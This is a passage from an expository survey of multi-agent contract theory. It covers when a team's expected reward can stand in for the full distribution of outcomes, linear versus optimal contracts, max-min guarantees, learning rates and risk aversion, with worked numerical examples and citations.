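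Both proofs start from the fact that any given team's profit is linear in v, with slope f(S). As v rises, steeper lines overtake flatter ones, so the best team's probability of success never falls. A larger team overtakes a smaller one when v exceeds the extra expected pay divided by the extra probability of success. Under OR, this ratio rises with each agent added, so the principal adds agents one by one as v rises. In the AND example, the ratio is 12 for the first agent and 4 for the second, so hiring exactly one agent is never optimal.

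In general, the best team jumps from nobody to everybody exactly when every smaller team costs more than the full team per unit of added success probability. When effort is hidden, complementarity alone doesn't guarantee this jump, but a stronger form of complementarity does.

Other technologies produce more complicated patterns. In simulations of a project with five parts that succeeds if a majority of them succeed, the best team first jumps to between one and three agents and then grows by one at a time. If the agents have different chances of success, the number of best teams can grow exponentially with the number of agents, even for an OR technology.

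Babaioff and colleagues also measured how much hidden effort costs, by comparing the total gain when the principal can see effort with the total gain when she can't, at the value of v where the ratio is largest. Under AND this ratio is

(q₁/q₀)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 − q₀/q₁.

With the probabilities used above, the ratio is 3.7 for two agents and 82 for five. The loss is largest at the value where the principal is just about to hire the whole team. There she is still willing to hire nobody, even though the team's work would be worth many times what the project is worth without it. Under OR, the ratio for two agents is only 1.5. For any technology in which each agent's effort adds less when others are working, the ratio is at most twice the number of agents. Monitoring effort is therefore likely to be worth more to a principal whose project fails if any single part fails.

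## When can a team's expected reward replace the full distribution of outcomes?

In the AND and OR examples, the principal chose her team using one number for each set of workers, the chance that the whole project succeeds. She could ignore how often each part succeeded, because her contract paid only for the project as a whole. Most recent work on teams likewise keeps only each team's expected reward f(S).

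Replacing the full distribution of outcomes with the team's expected reward is exact in two cases. In the first, the project can only succeed or fail, so the expected reward determines the whole distribution. In the second, the project has many possible outcomes, but everyone is risk neutral and each agent receives a fixed share of the reward. The expected reward then contains less information than the distribution, but the missing information doesn't affect anyone's expected payoff.

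### From a distribution to one number

Suppose each of n agents either works or stays idle. Let q_ω(S) be the probability of outcome ω when exactly the agents in S work, and let r(ω) be the reward that this outcome brings the principal. The team's expected reward is

f(S) = Σ_ω q_ω(S) · r(ω).

The function f gives the expected reward of each team, just as Rᵢ gives the expected reward of each action in the single-agent model. A full description of a project with ten agents and five outcomes requires 4,096 probabilities, four for each of the 1,024 possible teams, because the five probabilities for a team add up to 1 and four of them determine the fifth. The function f requires only 1,024 numbers, one for each team.

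In their 2006 paper, Babaioff and colleagues began with the general case, in which each combination of efforts leads to its own distribution of outcomes. They assumed that all parties were risk-neutral and so valued each distribution by its average. They then narrowed the model to projects that succeed or fail, which they thought captured "the main interesting ingredients". In an appendix to *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues extended a model with only success and failure to any finite number of outcomes, and showed that the problem of finding the best linear contract stays the same.

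### Projects that succeed or fail

If failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1, f(S) is the probability of success. The probability of failure is 1 − f(S), so f(S) determines the whole distribution.

Setting the value of success to 1 only changes the unit of money. In the first example with one agent, where success was worth 100, the bonus of 20 becomes a share of 0.2 and the principal's profit of 64 becomes 0.64. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) makes the same change of units for agents who can each take several actions.

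Many papers also assume that f is zero when nobody works. A principal who subtracts a constant from every f(S) to satisfy this assumption can reach the wrong decision. Suppose effort costs 0.1 and the chance of success is 0.8 with effort and 0.6 without. The agent needs a share of 0.5 to work, which leaves the principal with 0.4, so she does better to offer nothing and keep 0.6. If she subtracts 0.6 from both chances, they become 0.2 and 0. The agent still needs a share of 0.5, but hiring him now seems to earn her 0.1 instead of nothing. The subtraction leaves out what she pays him from rewards she would have received without his effort.

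Dütting and colleagues assume that f is zero when nobody works, while Babaioff and colleagues assume that even an idle team has some chance of success. The argument below for many outcomes holds under either assumption.

### Why paying for failure never helps

With two outcomes, the principal loses nothing by considering only linear contracts, as Dütting and colleagues proved for teams. Suppose a contract pays agent i an amount tᵢ(1) for success and tᵢ(0) for failure, and let his bonus be bᵢ = tᵢ(1) − tᵢ(0). When the agents in S work, his expected pay is

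tᵢ(0) + bᵢ f(S).

Writing S∖{i} for the team without agent i and S∪{i} for the team with him added, S is a Nash equilibrium when

bᵢ [f(S) − f(S∖{i})] ≥ cᵢ for every i in S,

bᵢ [f(S∪{i}) − f(S)] ≤ cᵢ for every i outside S.

As with a single agent, only the gap between the two payments affects his incentives.

If agent i's bonus is zero or more, the principal can subtract tᵢ(0) from both of his payments. This leaves his bonus, and therefore his incentives, unchanged and saves her tᵢ(0) whatever the outcome. Neither payment becomes negative, so the new contract satisfies limited liability.

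A contract could also pay the agent more for failure than for success. If extra effort never makes success less likely, he gains nothing by working, so he works only if effort costs him nothing. The principal can save money by cutting both payments to zero, and the agent will still be willing to do what he did before.

Once she has done this for every agent, the same team is willing to work, the contract costs no more than before, and it pays nothing for failure. Since failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1, the contract is linear, with αᵢ equal to agent i's payment for success.

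Dütting and colleagues' own proof works directly with the cheapest contract, which pays each worker just enough to make effort worthwhile. They also show that, for any given team, some contract can induce its members to work unless one of them has a positive cost of effort and adds nothing to the chance of success.

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Contracts*, use a different argument for a single agent who can take any set of actions. They keep his average pay for the original actions the same but pay him only when he succeeds. The larger bonus can only move him towards actions with a higher chance of success, which also benefits the principal.

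The result depends on failure being worth nothing. If a failed prototype still sells for scrap, a fixed share of the reward would pay the agents something for failing. The cheapest contract would still pay them only for success, so it would no longer be a fixed share of everything the principal receives.

### Many outcomes and linear contracts

With more than two outcomes, f(S) no longer determines the distribution, but it can still determine everyone's expected payoff. Under a linear contract, agent i receives αᵢr(ω) after outcome ω. His expected pay is therefore

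Σ_ω q_ω(S) · αᵢr(ω) = αᵢ · Σ_ω q_ω(S) · r(ω) = αᵢf(S).

If he is risk neutral, his payoff is αᵢf(S) − cᵢ when he works and αᵢf(S) when he does not. The principal keeps the rest of the reward, so she expects

(1 − Σᵢ αᵢ) · f(S).

The probabilities enter these payoffs only through f. If two projects have the same agents, costs and f, any list of shares creates the same game in both, however different their outcomes are, because each agent's payoff is the same for every set of workers. The Nash equilibria are therefore the same, and in each equilibrium the principal's expected profit is the same in both projects. The best linear contract for one project is therefore also the best linear contract for the other.

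If no reward exceeds 1, one of the two projects can be one that succeeds with probability f(S) and otherwise fails. A theorem about projects that succeed or fail can therefore also be applied to linear contracts with any number of outcomes. For example, *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) gives an algorithm for projects that succeed or fail and in which an agent adds less when more of the others work. The algorithm earns at least 1/3.287, or about 30%, of the best possible profit, up from an earlier guarantee of 1/258. With more than two outcomes, it still guarantees about 30% of what the best linear contract would earn.

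The argument still holds when there are extra rules about the shares. In *Equal-Pay Contracts*, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026) require all hired agents to receive the same payment for success. With many outcomes, the corresponding rule is that they all receive the same share. Whether a contract satisfies this rule does not depend on the distribution of outcomes.

The function f is also enough to show that every linear contract has an equilibrium. Dütting and colleagues define, for a given list of positive shares,

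φ(S) = f(S) − Σ cᵢ/αᵢ, with the sum taken over the agents in S.

When agent i starts or stops working, his own payoff changes by αᵢ times the change in φ. At the set of workers with the highest φ, no agent can raise φ by changing only his own choice, so no agent can raise his own payoff either. (Agents with a share of zero and a positive cost never work, so they can be left out.)

### Two projects with the same expected rewards

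In each of two example projects, two agents can each work at a cost of 0.2, and the reward is 0, 1/2 or 1. In the first project (table A), each agent who works tries a separate route to the same invention. Each route succeeds independently with probability 1/2, and one success is enough for the full reward. In the second (table B), one agent working alone always completes a basic version worth 1/2. If both agents work, there is a 1/2 chance that they complete a full version worth 1 instead.

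| Who works | A: reward 0 | A: reward 1/2 | A: reward 1 | B: reward 0 | B: reward 1/2 | B: reward 1 | f(S) in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either agent alone | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 |

These tables are the two extremes among projects with these rewards and this f. A lone worker's expected reward of 0.5 is consistent with any distribution of the form (a, 1 − 2a, a), where a is between 0 and 1/2. In table A, a is 1/2, and in table B it is 0. With two workers, the middle reward again never occurs in table A, and in table B it occurs as often as the expected reward allows.

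A linear contract with shares α₁ and α₂ creates the following game in both projects. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 0.75α₁ − 0.2, 0.75α₂ − 0.2 | 0.5α₁ − 0.2, 0.5α₂ |
| Agent 1 is idle | 0.5α₁, 0.5α₂ − 0.2 | 0, 0 |

For example, when both agents work, agent 1's expected pay in table A is 3/4 × α₁. In table B, it is 1/2 × α₁/2 + 1/2 × α₁, which is also 3/4 × α₁.

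If agent 2 is idle, agent 1 needs a share of at least 0.4 to be willing to work, because his effort adds 0.5 to the expected reward. If agent 2 works, agent 1's effort adds only 0.25, so he needs at least 0.8. If each agent has a share of 0.5, exactly one of them works in equilibrium. The function φ gives the same result because it is highest when exactly one agent works, with a value of 0.1, compared with 0 when neither works and −0.05 when both do.

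To get both agents to work, the principal would have to give away 1.6 times the reward. Her best linear contract gives one agent a share of 0.4 and the other nothing, so she earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in either project.

Under this contract, the worker in table A receives 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise, while in table B he receives 0.2 every time. His average payment is 0.2 in both cases, which just covers his cost.

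Table A describes the success-or-failure project that matches table B, and in it a lone worker succeeds half the time. Setting a minimum reward for success in table B would not produce the same match. If the minimum were 1, a lone worker would never succeed, and if it were 1/2, he would always succeed.

### Where the calculation can fail

The agents must be risk neutral, because the calculation counts uncertain pay at its average. Suppose a payment t gives an agent a utility of √t, and effort lowers his utility by 0.2. With a share α, a lone worker in table A gets an expected utility of 0.5√α from his pay, so he needs a share of 0.16 to make effort worthwhile. In table B, he receives α/2 for certain, so a share of 0.08 is enough. The best linear contracts therefore differ, even though f is the same.

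The principal has to be risk neutral too. If she were risk averse, she might prefer the certain profit of 0.3 in table B to an even chance of 0.6 or nothing in table A. Babaioff and colleagues describe risk aversion as a natural next step for their model. For a project with more than two outcomes, adding risk aversion would require more information than f.

Pay must also be proportional to the reward, because only then does αᵢ come out of the sum. In fact, a straight line is the only payment rule for which the average reward always determines average pay. To see this, compare a certain reward of r with a chance r of receiving 1 and nothing otherwise. Both have an average of r. If they lead to the same average pay, then

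t(r) = r · t(1) + (1 − r) · t(0),

which is a straight line in r. The rule can include a fixed payment t(0), but this adds to the principal's costs without changing anyone's incentives. Many ordinary pay schemes are not straight lines. For instance, a commission on rewards above a quota of 1/2 would give a lone worker something to aim for in table A but nothing in table B.

The agents and the principal must also share a reward that a court can verify. The school that pays its teachers by test scores does not meet this condition. If pay is proportional to the score, the teachers' incentives depend on the expected score from each set of efforts, while the school's benefit depends on expected learning. Averages are still enough, but each team now needs both the expected score and the expected learning. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies a similar case with a single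 agent, where the principal benefits from effort but pays according to a signal. The principal knows the average signal for each effort level but not the signal's distribution.

The common reward must be the only outcome the contract can depend on. In table A, if the principal could see which routes succeeded, she could pay each agent 0.4 whenever his own route succeeded. Working would then raise an agent's expected pay by 0.2, enough to cover his cost, whether or not the other agent worked. With both agents working, she would expect 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35, compared with 0.3 from the best linear contract on the common reward. The function f is the same whether or not she can see the routes, so she couldn't find this better contract from f alone.

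*Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) distinguishes models in which agents complete individual tasks from those in which they work on one joint project. It's natural to tie each agent's pay to his own result when tasks are individual, but there is no standard way to judge individual results in a joint project. Using the team's expected reward f alone is therefore reasonable when agents' contributions are hard to separate, but it would poorly describe a sales team that records each member's sales.

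The calculation also assumes that the agents choose their efforts before learning anything about the outcome. In table A, agent 2's effort adds 0.25 to the expected reward when agent 1 also works. This is the average of 0, which it adds if agent 1's route succeeds, and 0.5, which it adds if that route fails. Agent 2 needs a share of 0.8 to work when he chooses in advance, but if he could first see the result of agent 1's route, a share of 0.4 would be enough to make him work after a failure.

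### Is linear pay also the best pay?

When risk-neutral agents receive fixed shares of the reward, only the expected reward matters. This doesn't imply that the principal should pay them fixed shares. But when success and failure are the only outcomes, the proof about payments for failure shows that no other contract is better for her.

With more outcomes, the principal can sometimes earn more than the best linear contract gives her. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, the best linear contract earned her 3 and the best contract of any kind earned her 3.5. The principal in table B can also beat her linear profit of 0.3 by paying only for the full version. Two projects with the same f always have the same best linear contract, but their best contracts overall may be quite different.

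A researcher cannot use a model that contains only f to check whether linear pay is best, because the cost of a non-linear contract depends on the rest of the distribution. The researcher might reason in a circle, using f because the contracts are linear and then considering only linear contracts because the model contains only f. The case for linear pay with many outcomes needs a different basis, such as its simplicity or the profit it guarantees to a principal who knows only f.

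With two outcomes, f describes the whole distribution, but linear pay is best only under further conditions. One is limited liability. Without it, the principal may earn more by selling the project to a risk-neutral agent than by paying the best bonus. Another is that the agents have no better alternative to the job. If they have one and dislike risk, it can be cheaper to match it partly with guaranteed pay, as in the earlier contract with payments of 2.89 and 0.49.

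In *Combinatorial Contract Design*, Feldman (2025) lists outcomes beyond success and failure as a direction for future research on a single agent who can combine many actions. Dütting and colleagues had already extended their results for that model to linear contracts with many outcomes. They left open how to compute the best contract when contracts need not be linear, which requires knowing each outcome's probability as well as the expected reward.

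## What does the principal lose by using only expected rewards, and when is that worth it?

In table B, two agents working together have a 50% chance of completing the full version, and one working alone has no chance. Under the best linear contract, the principal hires one agent and earns 0.30.

Suppose the principal pays each agent 0.4 for the full version and nothing for the basic one. If both work, each expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which just covers his effort. If one of them stops, the full version becomes impossible and he is paid nothing, so he is no better off. The principal expects to keep 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 when both work.

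The full version appears only if both agents work, so a bonus for that outcome alone is a cheap way to motivate them. A principal who knows only f cannot find this contract, and she hires a different team because the second agent looks too expensive based on f.

But the bonus is risky if the principal knows only f. Here is what she earns from each of the two contracts in three projects with the same f. In the third project, one worker produces 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and two workers produce 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

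| Contract | Table A | Table B | Third project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 0.4 to one agent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 to each agent for a reward of 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 |

In table A, only one agent works under the bonus, and the other collects the same bonus without working. In the third project, neither agent works. An agent working alone would expect a bonus of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is less than his effort costs. If his colleague is already working, his effort raises the chance of a bonus only from 0.4 to 0.5, so he gains even less from it.

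The principal cannot find the best contract from f alone, but she can use f to bound how much more it could earn her. An agent can always stay idle and lose nothing, so no contract earns her more than the largest total gain, which is the maximum of f(S) minus the workers' costs. That maximum is 0.35 here, so the linear contract earns at least six-sevenths of what any contract could, whatever the distribution of outcomes.

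### How large can the loss be with one agent?

Linear pay can cost the principal money even when each action's reward is certain. Suppose an agent produces a reward of 1 without effort and can raise it to 3 at a cost to himself of 4/3. If the principal pays him 4/3 only for a reward of 3, she keeps 5/3. A linear contract must give him a 2/3 share to induce the effort, because he receives his share of the first 1 whether or not he works. That leaves her with 1, the same as if she offered nothing.

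In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues turned this into a family of examples with any number of actions. Each action leads to one outcome for certain. The rewards grow by a factor of 1/ε from one action to the next, where ε is a small number, and the costs grow almost as fast. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the numbers are:

| Action | Reward | Effort cost | Total gain | Share needed | Principal's linear profit |
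|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

Under a linear contract, each step up to the next action multiplies the reward by ten but divides the principal's share by ten, so her profit stays at 1. A contract that pays 996.3 for a reward of 1,000 and nothing otherwise earns her 3.7. As ε shrinks, the total gain from the last of n actions approaches n, and so does the ratio of her profit under the best contract to her profit under the best linear one.

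The ratio can never exceed n. To see why, list the actions that some linear contract induces, in order of expected reward, and let αᵢ be the share at which the agent switches from action i − 1 to action i. He is indifferent between the two at that share, so the extra cost is αᵢ times the extra reward. The total gain therefore rises by

(1 − αᵢ)(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) ≤ (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ.

The right side is the principal's profit from inducing action i with a linear contract. Adding up the steps shows that the largest total gain is at most the sum of n such profits, and so at most n times the best of them. No contract can earn more than the largest total gain.

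Dütting and colleagues also found limits that do not depend on the number of actions. If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, the worst ratio between what the best contract earns and what the best linear one earns is Θ(log H), meaning it grows in proportion to the logarithm of H. To prove the upper bound, they group the actions into bands within which the expected reward at most doubles, and show that the ratio is at most twice the number of bands. Expected rewards between 1 and 1,000 fit into ten bands, so the best contract earns at most 20 times as much as the best linear one. If the highest cost is C times the lowest, the worst ratio is Θ(log C). A very large loss therefore requires many actions, a huge spread of expected rewards and a huge spread of costs.

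The ratio has no upper limit even when there are only three outcomes. The monotone likelihood ratio property does not bound it either, since the family in the table has that property. *Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) studies an agent who can take n actions one after another, and the ratio can also be of order n in that setting with only three outcomes.

These are worst cases, and the principal loses much less with smoother technologies. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* gives a formula for an agent whose effort can take any value. If the principal's benefit grows with the square root of effort and the agent's cost with its square, the best linear contract earns her 79% of the first best. The worst cases also depend on an agent who changes his action for the slightest advantage. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) shows that if he will accept an action whose payoff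 is within a fixed tolerance of his best, some linear contract secures a fraction of the largest total gain, and that fraction depends only on the tolerance.

### Can a team lose more?

For a team, the answer depends on how the agents' efforts combine. Suppose first that f is subadditive, so that a team's expected reward is never more than the sum of what its members would produce if each worked alone. Suppose also that nobody's idleness produces anything, so f is zero for an empty team. Hiring agent i alone then takes a share of cᵢ/f({i}) and earns the principal f({i}) − cᵢ, the whole gain from his work. Any contract that gets the agents in S to work earns at most

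f(S) − Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ (f({i}) − cᵢ), with both sums taken over the agents in S.

At least one of the n agents must account for 1/n or more of the right side of the inequality, so the principal can hire that agent alone and earn at least 1/n of what she could earn under any contract. In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues use a similar inequality to compare the best single hire with the best team under linear pay. The principal can't earn more than the total gain under any contract, so the comparison also extends to non-linear contracts.

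With ten agents, using only expected rewards can leave the principal with a tenth of what she could otherwise earn. Suppose each agent adds 10 to the reward for certain, at a cost of 6. Each needs a 0.6 share of the reward to work, so the principal can afford only one agent and earns 4. If she instead pays everyone 6 when the reward reaches 100 and nothing otherwise, all ten are willing to work and she earns 40. This is the group bonus that Holmström's principal pays, and paying each agent a fixed share of the reward cannot reproduce it.

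When agents are complements, the principal's relative loss has no limit, even with only two agents. Suppose a lone worker produces 0.2 for certain, a pair produces 0.6, and effort costs each agent 0.2. A lone worker needs the whole reward to be willing to work. Each member of a pair adds 0.4 and so needs half the reward, which again leaves the principal with nothing. If she instead pays each agent 0.2 only when the reward is 0.6, she keeps 0.2. Both examples leave out luck, which would make the outcome that triggers a group bonus weaker evidence of effort, so they show how large the loss can be rather than how large it usually is.

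*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* also gives a bound for teams, but on output rather than profit. The bound applies to agents who share their whole output and whose production function scales as a fixed power of effort. If that power is 1/2, a team of n using fixed shares can produce at least 1/(2n) of the largest output whose value covers the cost of effort.

### What can linear pay guarantee?

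A principal who knows only f doesn't know her profit under a non-linear contract, so she can't maximise it. She can still compare contracts by their guaranteed profit, which is the lowest profit she could make across all the projects that fit what she knows. A contract is max-min optimal if no other contract has a higher guaranteed profit.

Dütting and colleagues proved that some linear contract is max-min optimal for teams. Their principal knows the agents' costs, every team's expected reward f(S) and the list of possible rewards, which runs from 0 to a maximum of r̄. The proof has four steps.

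1. Take the best linear contract. It earns the same profit in every project with this f, so that profit is also its guarantee.
2. Take any other contract, and consider a project in which team S earns r̄ with probability f(S)/r̄ and otherwise nothing. Its expected reward is f(S), so the principal cannot rule this project out.
3. That project can only succeed or fail, and failure is worth nothing. Linear pay is therefore best in it, and the other contract earns at most as much there as the best linear one.
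4. The other contract's guarantee cannot exceed what it earns in this one project. So it is no higher than the guarantee of the best linear contract.

Table A is the all-or-nothing project for the example's f. No contract earns more than 0.30 there, so none can guarantee more than 0.30. The bonus for a reward of 1 guarantees nothing because of the third project.

The theorem assumes that the agents play the Nash equilibrium that is best for the principal. It also does not rule out a non-linear contract with an equally good guarantee. The original proof, for one agent, compared the payments with a straight line between the lowest and highest outcomes. In *Combinatorial Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues extended the result to an agent who can choose any set of actions.

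The agents may not know the distribution either. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* considers a team in which each agent is essential and no one is sure how effort affects the spread of results. It requires the agents' effort choices to form a Nash equilibrium under every distribution with the given averages. If any agent's pay is not a straight-line function of output, only zero effort meets this requirement. But the requirement is severe, since it rules out a set of efforts if even one far-fetched distribution would give an agent a reason to deviate.

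### What if the agent has options the principal doesn't know about?

In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved a different guarantee, for a principal who knows some of the agent's actions completely but may be unaware of others. If at least one known action produces a positive total gain, a linear contract again has the best guarantee. Dütting and colleagues present this result in their introductory survey.

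The reason linear pay works is that it ties the two parties' fortunes together. If the agent gets a share α, the principal's profit is always (1 − α)/α times his pay, a link that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives as the meaning of the theorem. Suppose a known action has expected reward R and cost c. The agent will not choose anything that leaves him with less than αR − c, so his expected pay is at least that much, and the principal's profit is at least

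((1 − α)/α) · (αR − c).

This guarantee is highest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². Under a non-linear contract, an unknown action could raise the agent's pay while lowering the principal's profit.

In the first example with one agent, where effort costs 10 and raises the chance of earning 100 from 0.3 to 0.8, the cheapest contract that induces effort pays the agent a share of 0.2. The formula gives a share of about 0.354.

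| What else the agent can do | Principal's profit with a share of 0.2 | With a share of 0.354 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 51.7 |
| A costless shortcut that succeeds 31% of the time | 24.8 | 51.7 |
| The worst possible alternative | 24 | 33.4 |

The smaller share leaves the agent indifferent between working and idling, so a shortcut only slightly better than idling would tempt him. The larger share helps protect the principal against such shortcuts, but leaves her 12.3 worse off if there are none. Whether it is worth it depends on how likely she thinks they are. Knowing f exactly doesn't protect her from them, because f covers only the actions in the model.

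Dai and Toikka extended Carroll's theorem to teams in 2022. According to *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024), they showed that a principal who commits to one contract again gets the best guarantee by giving each agent a fixed share of the common output. The 2024 paper studies principals who choose the shares by lottery instead.

### Is the worst case plausible?

*Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) objects that a principal may want a robust contract and still rule out some technologies as implausible. It also points out that existing arguments for linear pay rely on one agent being able to affect another's performance directly. This is unlikely when, for example, salespeople work in separate cities.

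The objection also applies to the proof based on f, because its second step relies on a project in which every team either achieves the highest possible reward or produces nothing. A search for a new drug may fit that description, but a shop with hundreds of small orders a month does not, since its monthly sales never jump between zero and the maximum.

Even rough knowledge of the distribution can let the principal earn more than she would with linear pay. Suppose the principal in the example knows f and also knows that a lone worker completes the full version at most 2% of the time and that a pair ends up with nothing at most 2% of the time. She can then offer each agent a bonus of about 0.417 if the full version is completed. When the other agent works, an agent's effort raises the chance of that version by at least 48 percentage points, so his expected pay rises by at least 0.2, which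 covers his cost of effort. A pair completes the full version at most 52% of the time, so the principal pays at most 0.433 on average for the two bonuses. She keeps at least 0.317, compared with 0.30 under the best linear contract.

The max-min theorem is therefore a good argument for linear pay when the principal has no idea how rewards vary around their averages, but a weak one when she has learned something about that variation from years of watching similar teams.

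### Which contract is easier to learn?

A principal who starts out knowing little can experiment. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied such a principal in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*. In each of N rounds, she offers a contract to a new agent, sees only the outcome, and adjusts the next contract. They measured her regret, the total profit she misses by not using the best fixed contract of a given kind from the start.

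For linear contracts, regret over N rounds grows as N^(2/3), so the average loss per round shrinks as N^(−1/3). With m outcomes and no restriction on the contract, the paper's best method has a regret of about N^(1 − 1/(2m+1)). This is nearly proportional to N when m is large, so the principal's average loss per round falls very slowly.

Linear pay is easier to learn because the principal loses little by setting the agent's share slightly too high. If the reward is at most 1 and the share is 0.01 too high, she loses at most 0.01 per round, since a higher share can only move the agent towards actions with higher expected rewards. With a separate payment for each outcome, a tiny change in the wrong direction can make the agent switch to a much worse action.

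Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, found the exact rate at which regret grows with general contracts, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate is N^(m/(m+1)), where m is the number of outcomes, including failure. They also found that the earlier proof of a lower bound on regret does not establish its stated rate for more than two outcomes. With two outcomes, regret grows as N^(2/3), the same as for linear contracts. With ten, it grows as N^(10/11). If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, a principal needs 10⁶ rounds to reduce her average loss to 0.01 with linear contracts, and 10²² rounds with general contracts and ten outcomes.

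Each of these rates measures the distance to a different target. In table B, the best linear contract would give the principal 0.30 and the best contract overall would give her 0.35, so she would still prefer to learn the latter if she could wait long enough. With ten outcomes, however, learning it would in the worst case take longer than any principal would wait.

The worst-case examples of Zhu and colleagues, though, use a number of actions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, studied agents who either work or don't and who differ only in how costly they find effort. For these agents, general contracts achieve regret of order N^(2/3) with any number of outcomes, and √N if every agent has the same unknown cost. The principal only has to learn one number,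 the gap in expected pay between working and idling that is worth offering. But she must already know the distribution of outcomes with and without effort, and a principal who has only f does not. All these results involve one agent per round, so they do not show how fast a principal could learn the shares for a whole team.

### When agents dislike risk

With risk-averse agents, the first step of the max-min proof fails, because a linear contract is no longer worth the same to an agent in every project with the same f. In one standard model, though, the average remains nearly sufficient. Suppose an agent's utility from an amount of money w is −e^(−ρw), where a larger ρ means more aversion to risk, and the reward is normally distributed with mean f(S) and variance σ². If he has a share α, his pay has mean αf(S) and variance α²σ². For a normal distribution, the average of e^(−ρw) is e raised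 to the power −ρ(mean − ½ρ · variance). So his pay is worth as much to him as a certain payment of

αf(S) − ½ρα²σ².

The second term is a deduction for risk. If σ² doesn't depend on who works, this deduction is the same whether or not the agent works, so it cancels out of his incentive constraint. The share that makes effort worthwhile is then the same as for a risk-neutral agent, and f is enough to find it.

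The charge still matters when the principal decides whom to hire. A normally distributed reward can be negative, so this model drops limited liability and lets her add or subtract a fixed payment. She sets it so that each agent is just willing to take the job, so she bears the cost of his risk. With f from the two tables and outside offers worth nothing, hiring one agent with a share of 0.4 earns her 0.30 − 0.08ρσ². Hiring both with shares of 0.8 each earns her 0.35 − 0.64ρσ². The second agent is worth hiring only if ρσ² is below about 0.09, so she needs to know ρσ² as well as f.

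If effort changes the variance of the results, the principal needs to know the variance for every team. An agent whose effort makes results steadier reduces his own risk by working, so a smaller share is enough to motivate him. With other utility functions or distributions, even the mean and variance may not be sufficient.

### When the principal sees more than the common reward

By the informativeness principle, more signals about effort can be valuable, and f contains none of them. Averages may still be enough to give the best guarantee. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* studies a principal who sees several signals of one agent's work, such as sales and customer ratings, but knows only their averages. She gets her best guarantee by paying a fixed rate for each signal and adding up the payments. She could not set those rates from a single expected reward.

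The principal can lose much more by using only expected rewards when each agent has his own outcome. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (2023), by Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, studies such teams. Each agent's action determines the probabilities of his own outcome, and the principal's reward depends on the combination of all outcomes. She can then pay each agent for his own outcome instead of the team's.

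The AND and OR projects show how much difference this can make. If the principal can see which parts succeeded, she can get an agent to work by paying him a bonus of 2 when his own part succeeds. Effort costs him 1 and raises that part's chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4, so his expected bonus rises by 1, which is just enough to cover the effort. The bonus costs her 1.5 on average, whatever the other agent does. The table gives the values of success above which she hires each team.

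| Technology | Team | Pay depends on the whole project | Pay depends on each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both agents | 6 | 6 |
| OR | One agent | 5.8 | 4 |
| OR | Both agents | 103 | 12 |

Under AND, the principal gains nothing by seeing each agent's result separately. When the other agent works, the project is three times as likely to succeed if an agent works as if he doesn't, and so is his own part, so the two results are equally good evidence of his effort. Under OR, the project's success is weak evidence of one agent's effort when the other is working, so separate results make the second agent far cheaper to hire. She still needs f to work out what a second agent would add, but f no longer determines what she has to pay him.

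## What must each worker be paid, and which team should the principal hire?

A principal who pays fixed shares can predict how every team will behave from f and the costs of effort. To find her best linear contract, she can follow the same two steps as Grossman and Hart's principal with a single agent, first working out the cheapest shares for each team and then comparing the profits. The first step takes a line of algebra, but the second can be too hard for any known algorithm when there are many agents to choose from. A principal who has to estimate f may get both steps wrong.

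### The smallest share that keeps an agent working

Suppose the principal wants exactly the agents in S to work, and agent i is one of them. His share of what his effort adds to the expected reward has to cover his cost, so he is willing to work when

αᵢ ≥ cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S∖{i})).

The smallest share that keeps him working is his cost divided by his marginal contribution. Agents outside S get no share, and the principal loses by paying the others more than these minimum shares, so her best profit from team S is

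g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ/(f(S) − f(S∖{i}))) · f(S), with the sum taken over the agents in S.

Dütting and colleagues use this formula to turn the design of a contract into the choice of a team, since the principal only has to find the S with the largest g(S). If an agent with a positive cost adds nothing to the team, g(S) counts as minus infinity. (The shares make S a Nash equilibrium, but the same contract may have other equilibria.)

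The formula implies that, when effort costs are equal, an agent must be promised a larger share if his effort adds less to the chance of success. Suppose a project succeeds 20% of the time without any effort. Agent 1 adds 0.5 to the chance of success and agent 2 adds 0.1, whether or not the other works, and effort costs each of them 0.05. Agent 1 needs a share of 0.1, while agent 2 needs 0.5. Agent 2's effort raises his chance of being paid by only a fifth as much, so his payment must be five times as large to make the same effort worthwhile.

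His expected pay is also larger. In general, agent i expects

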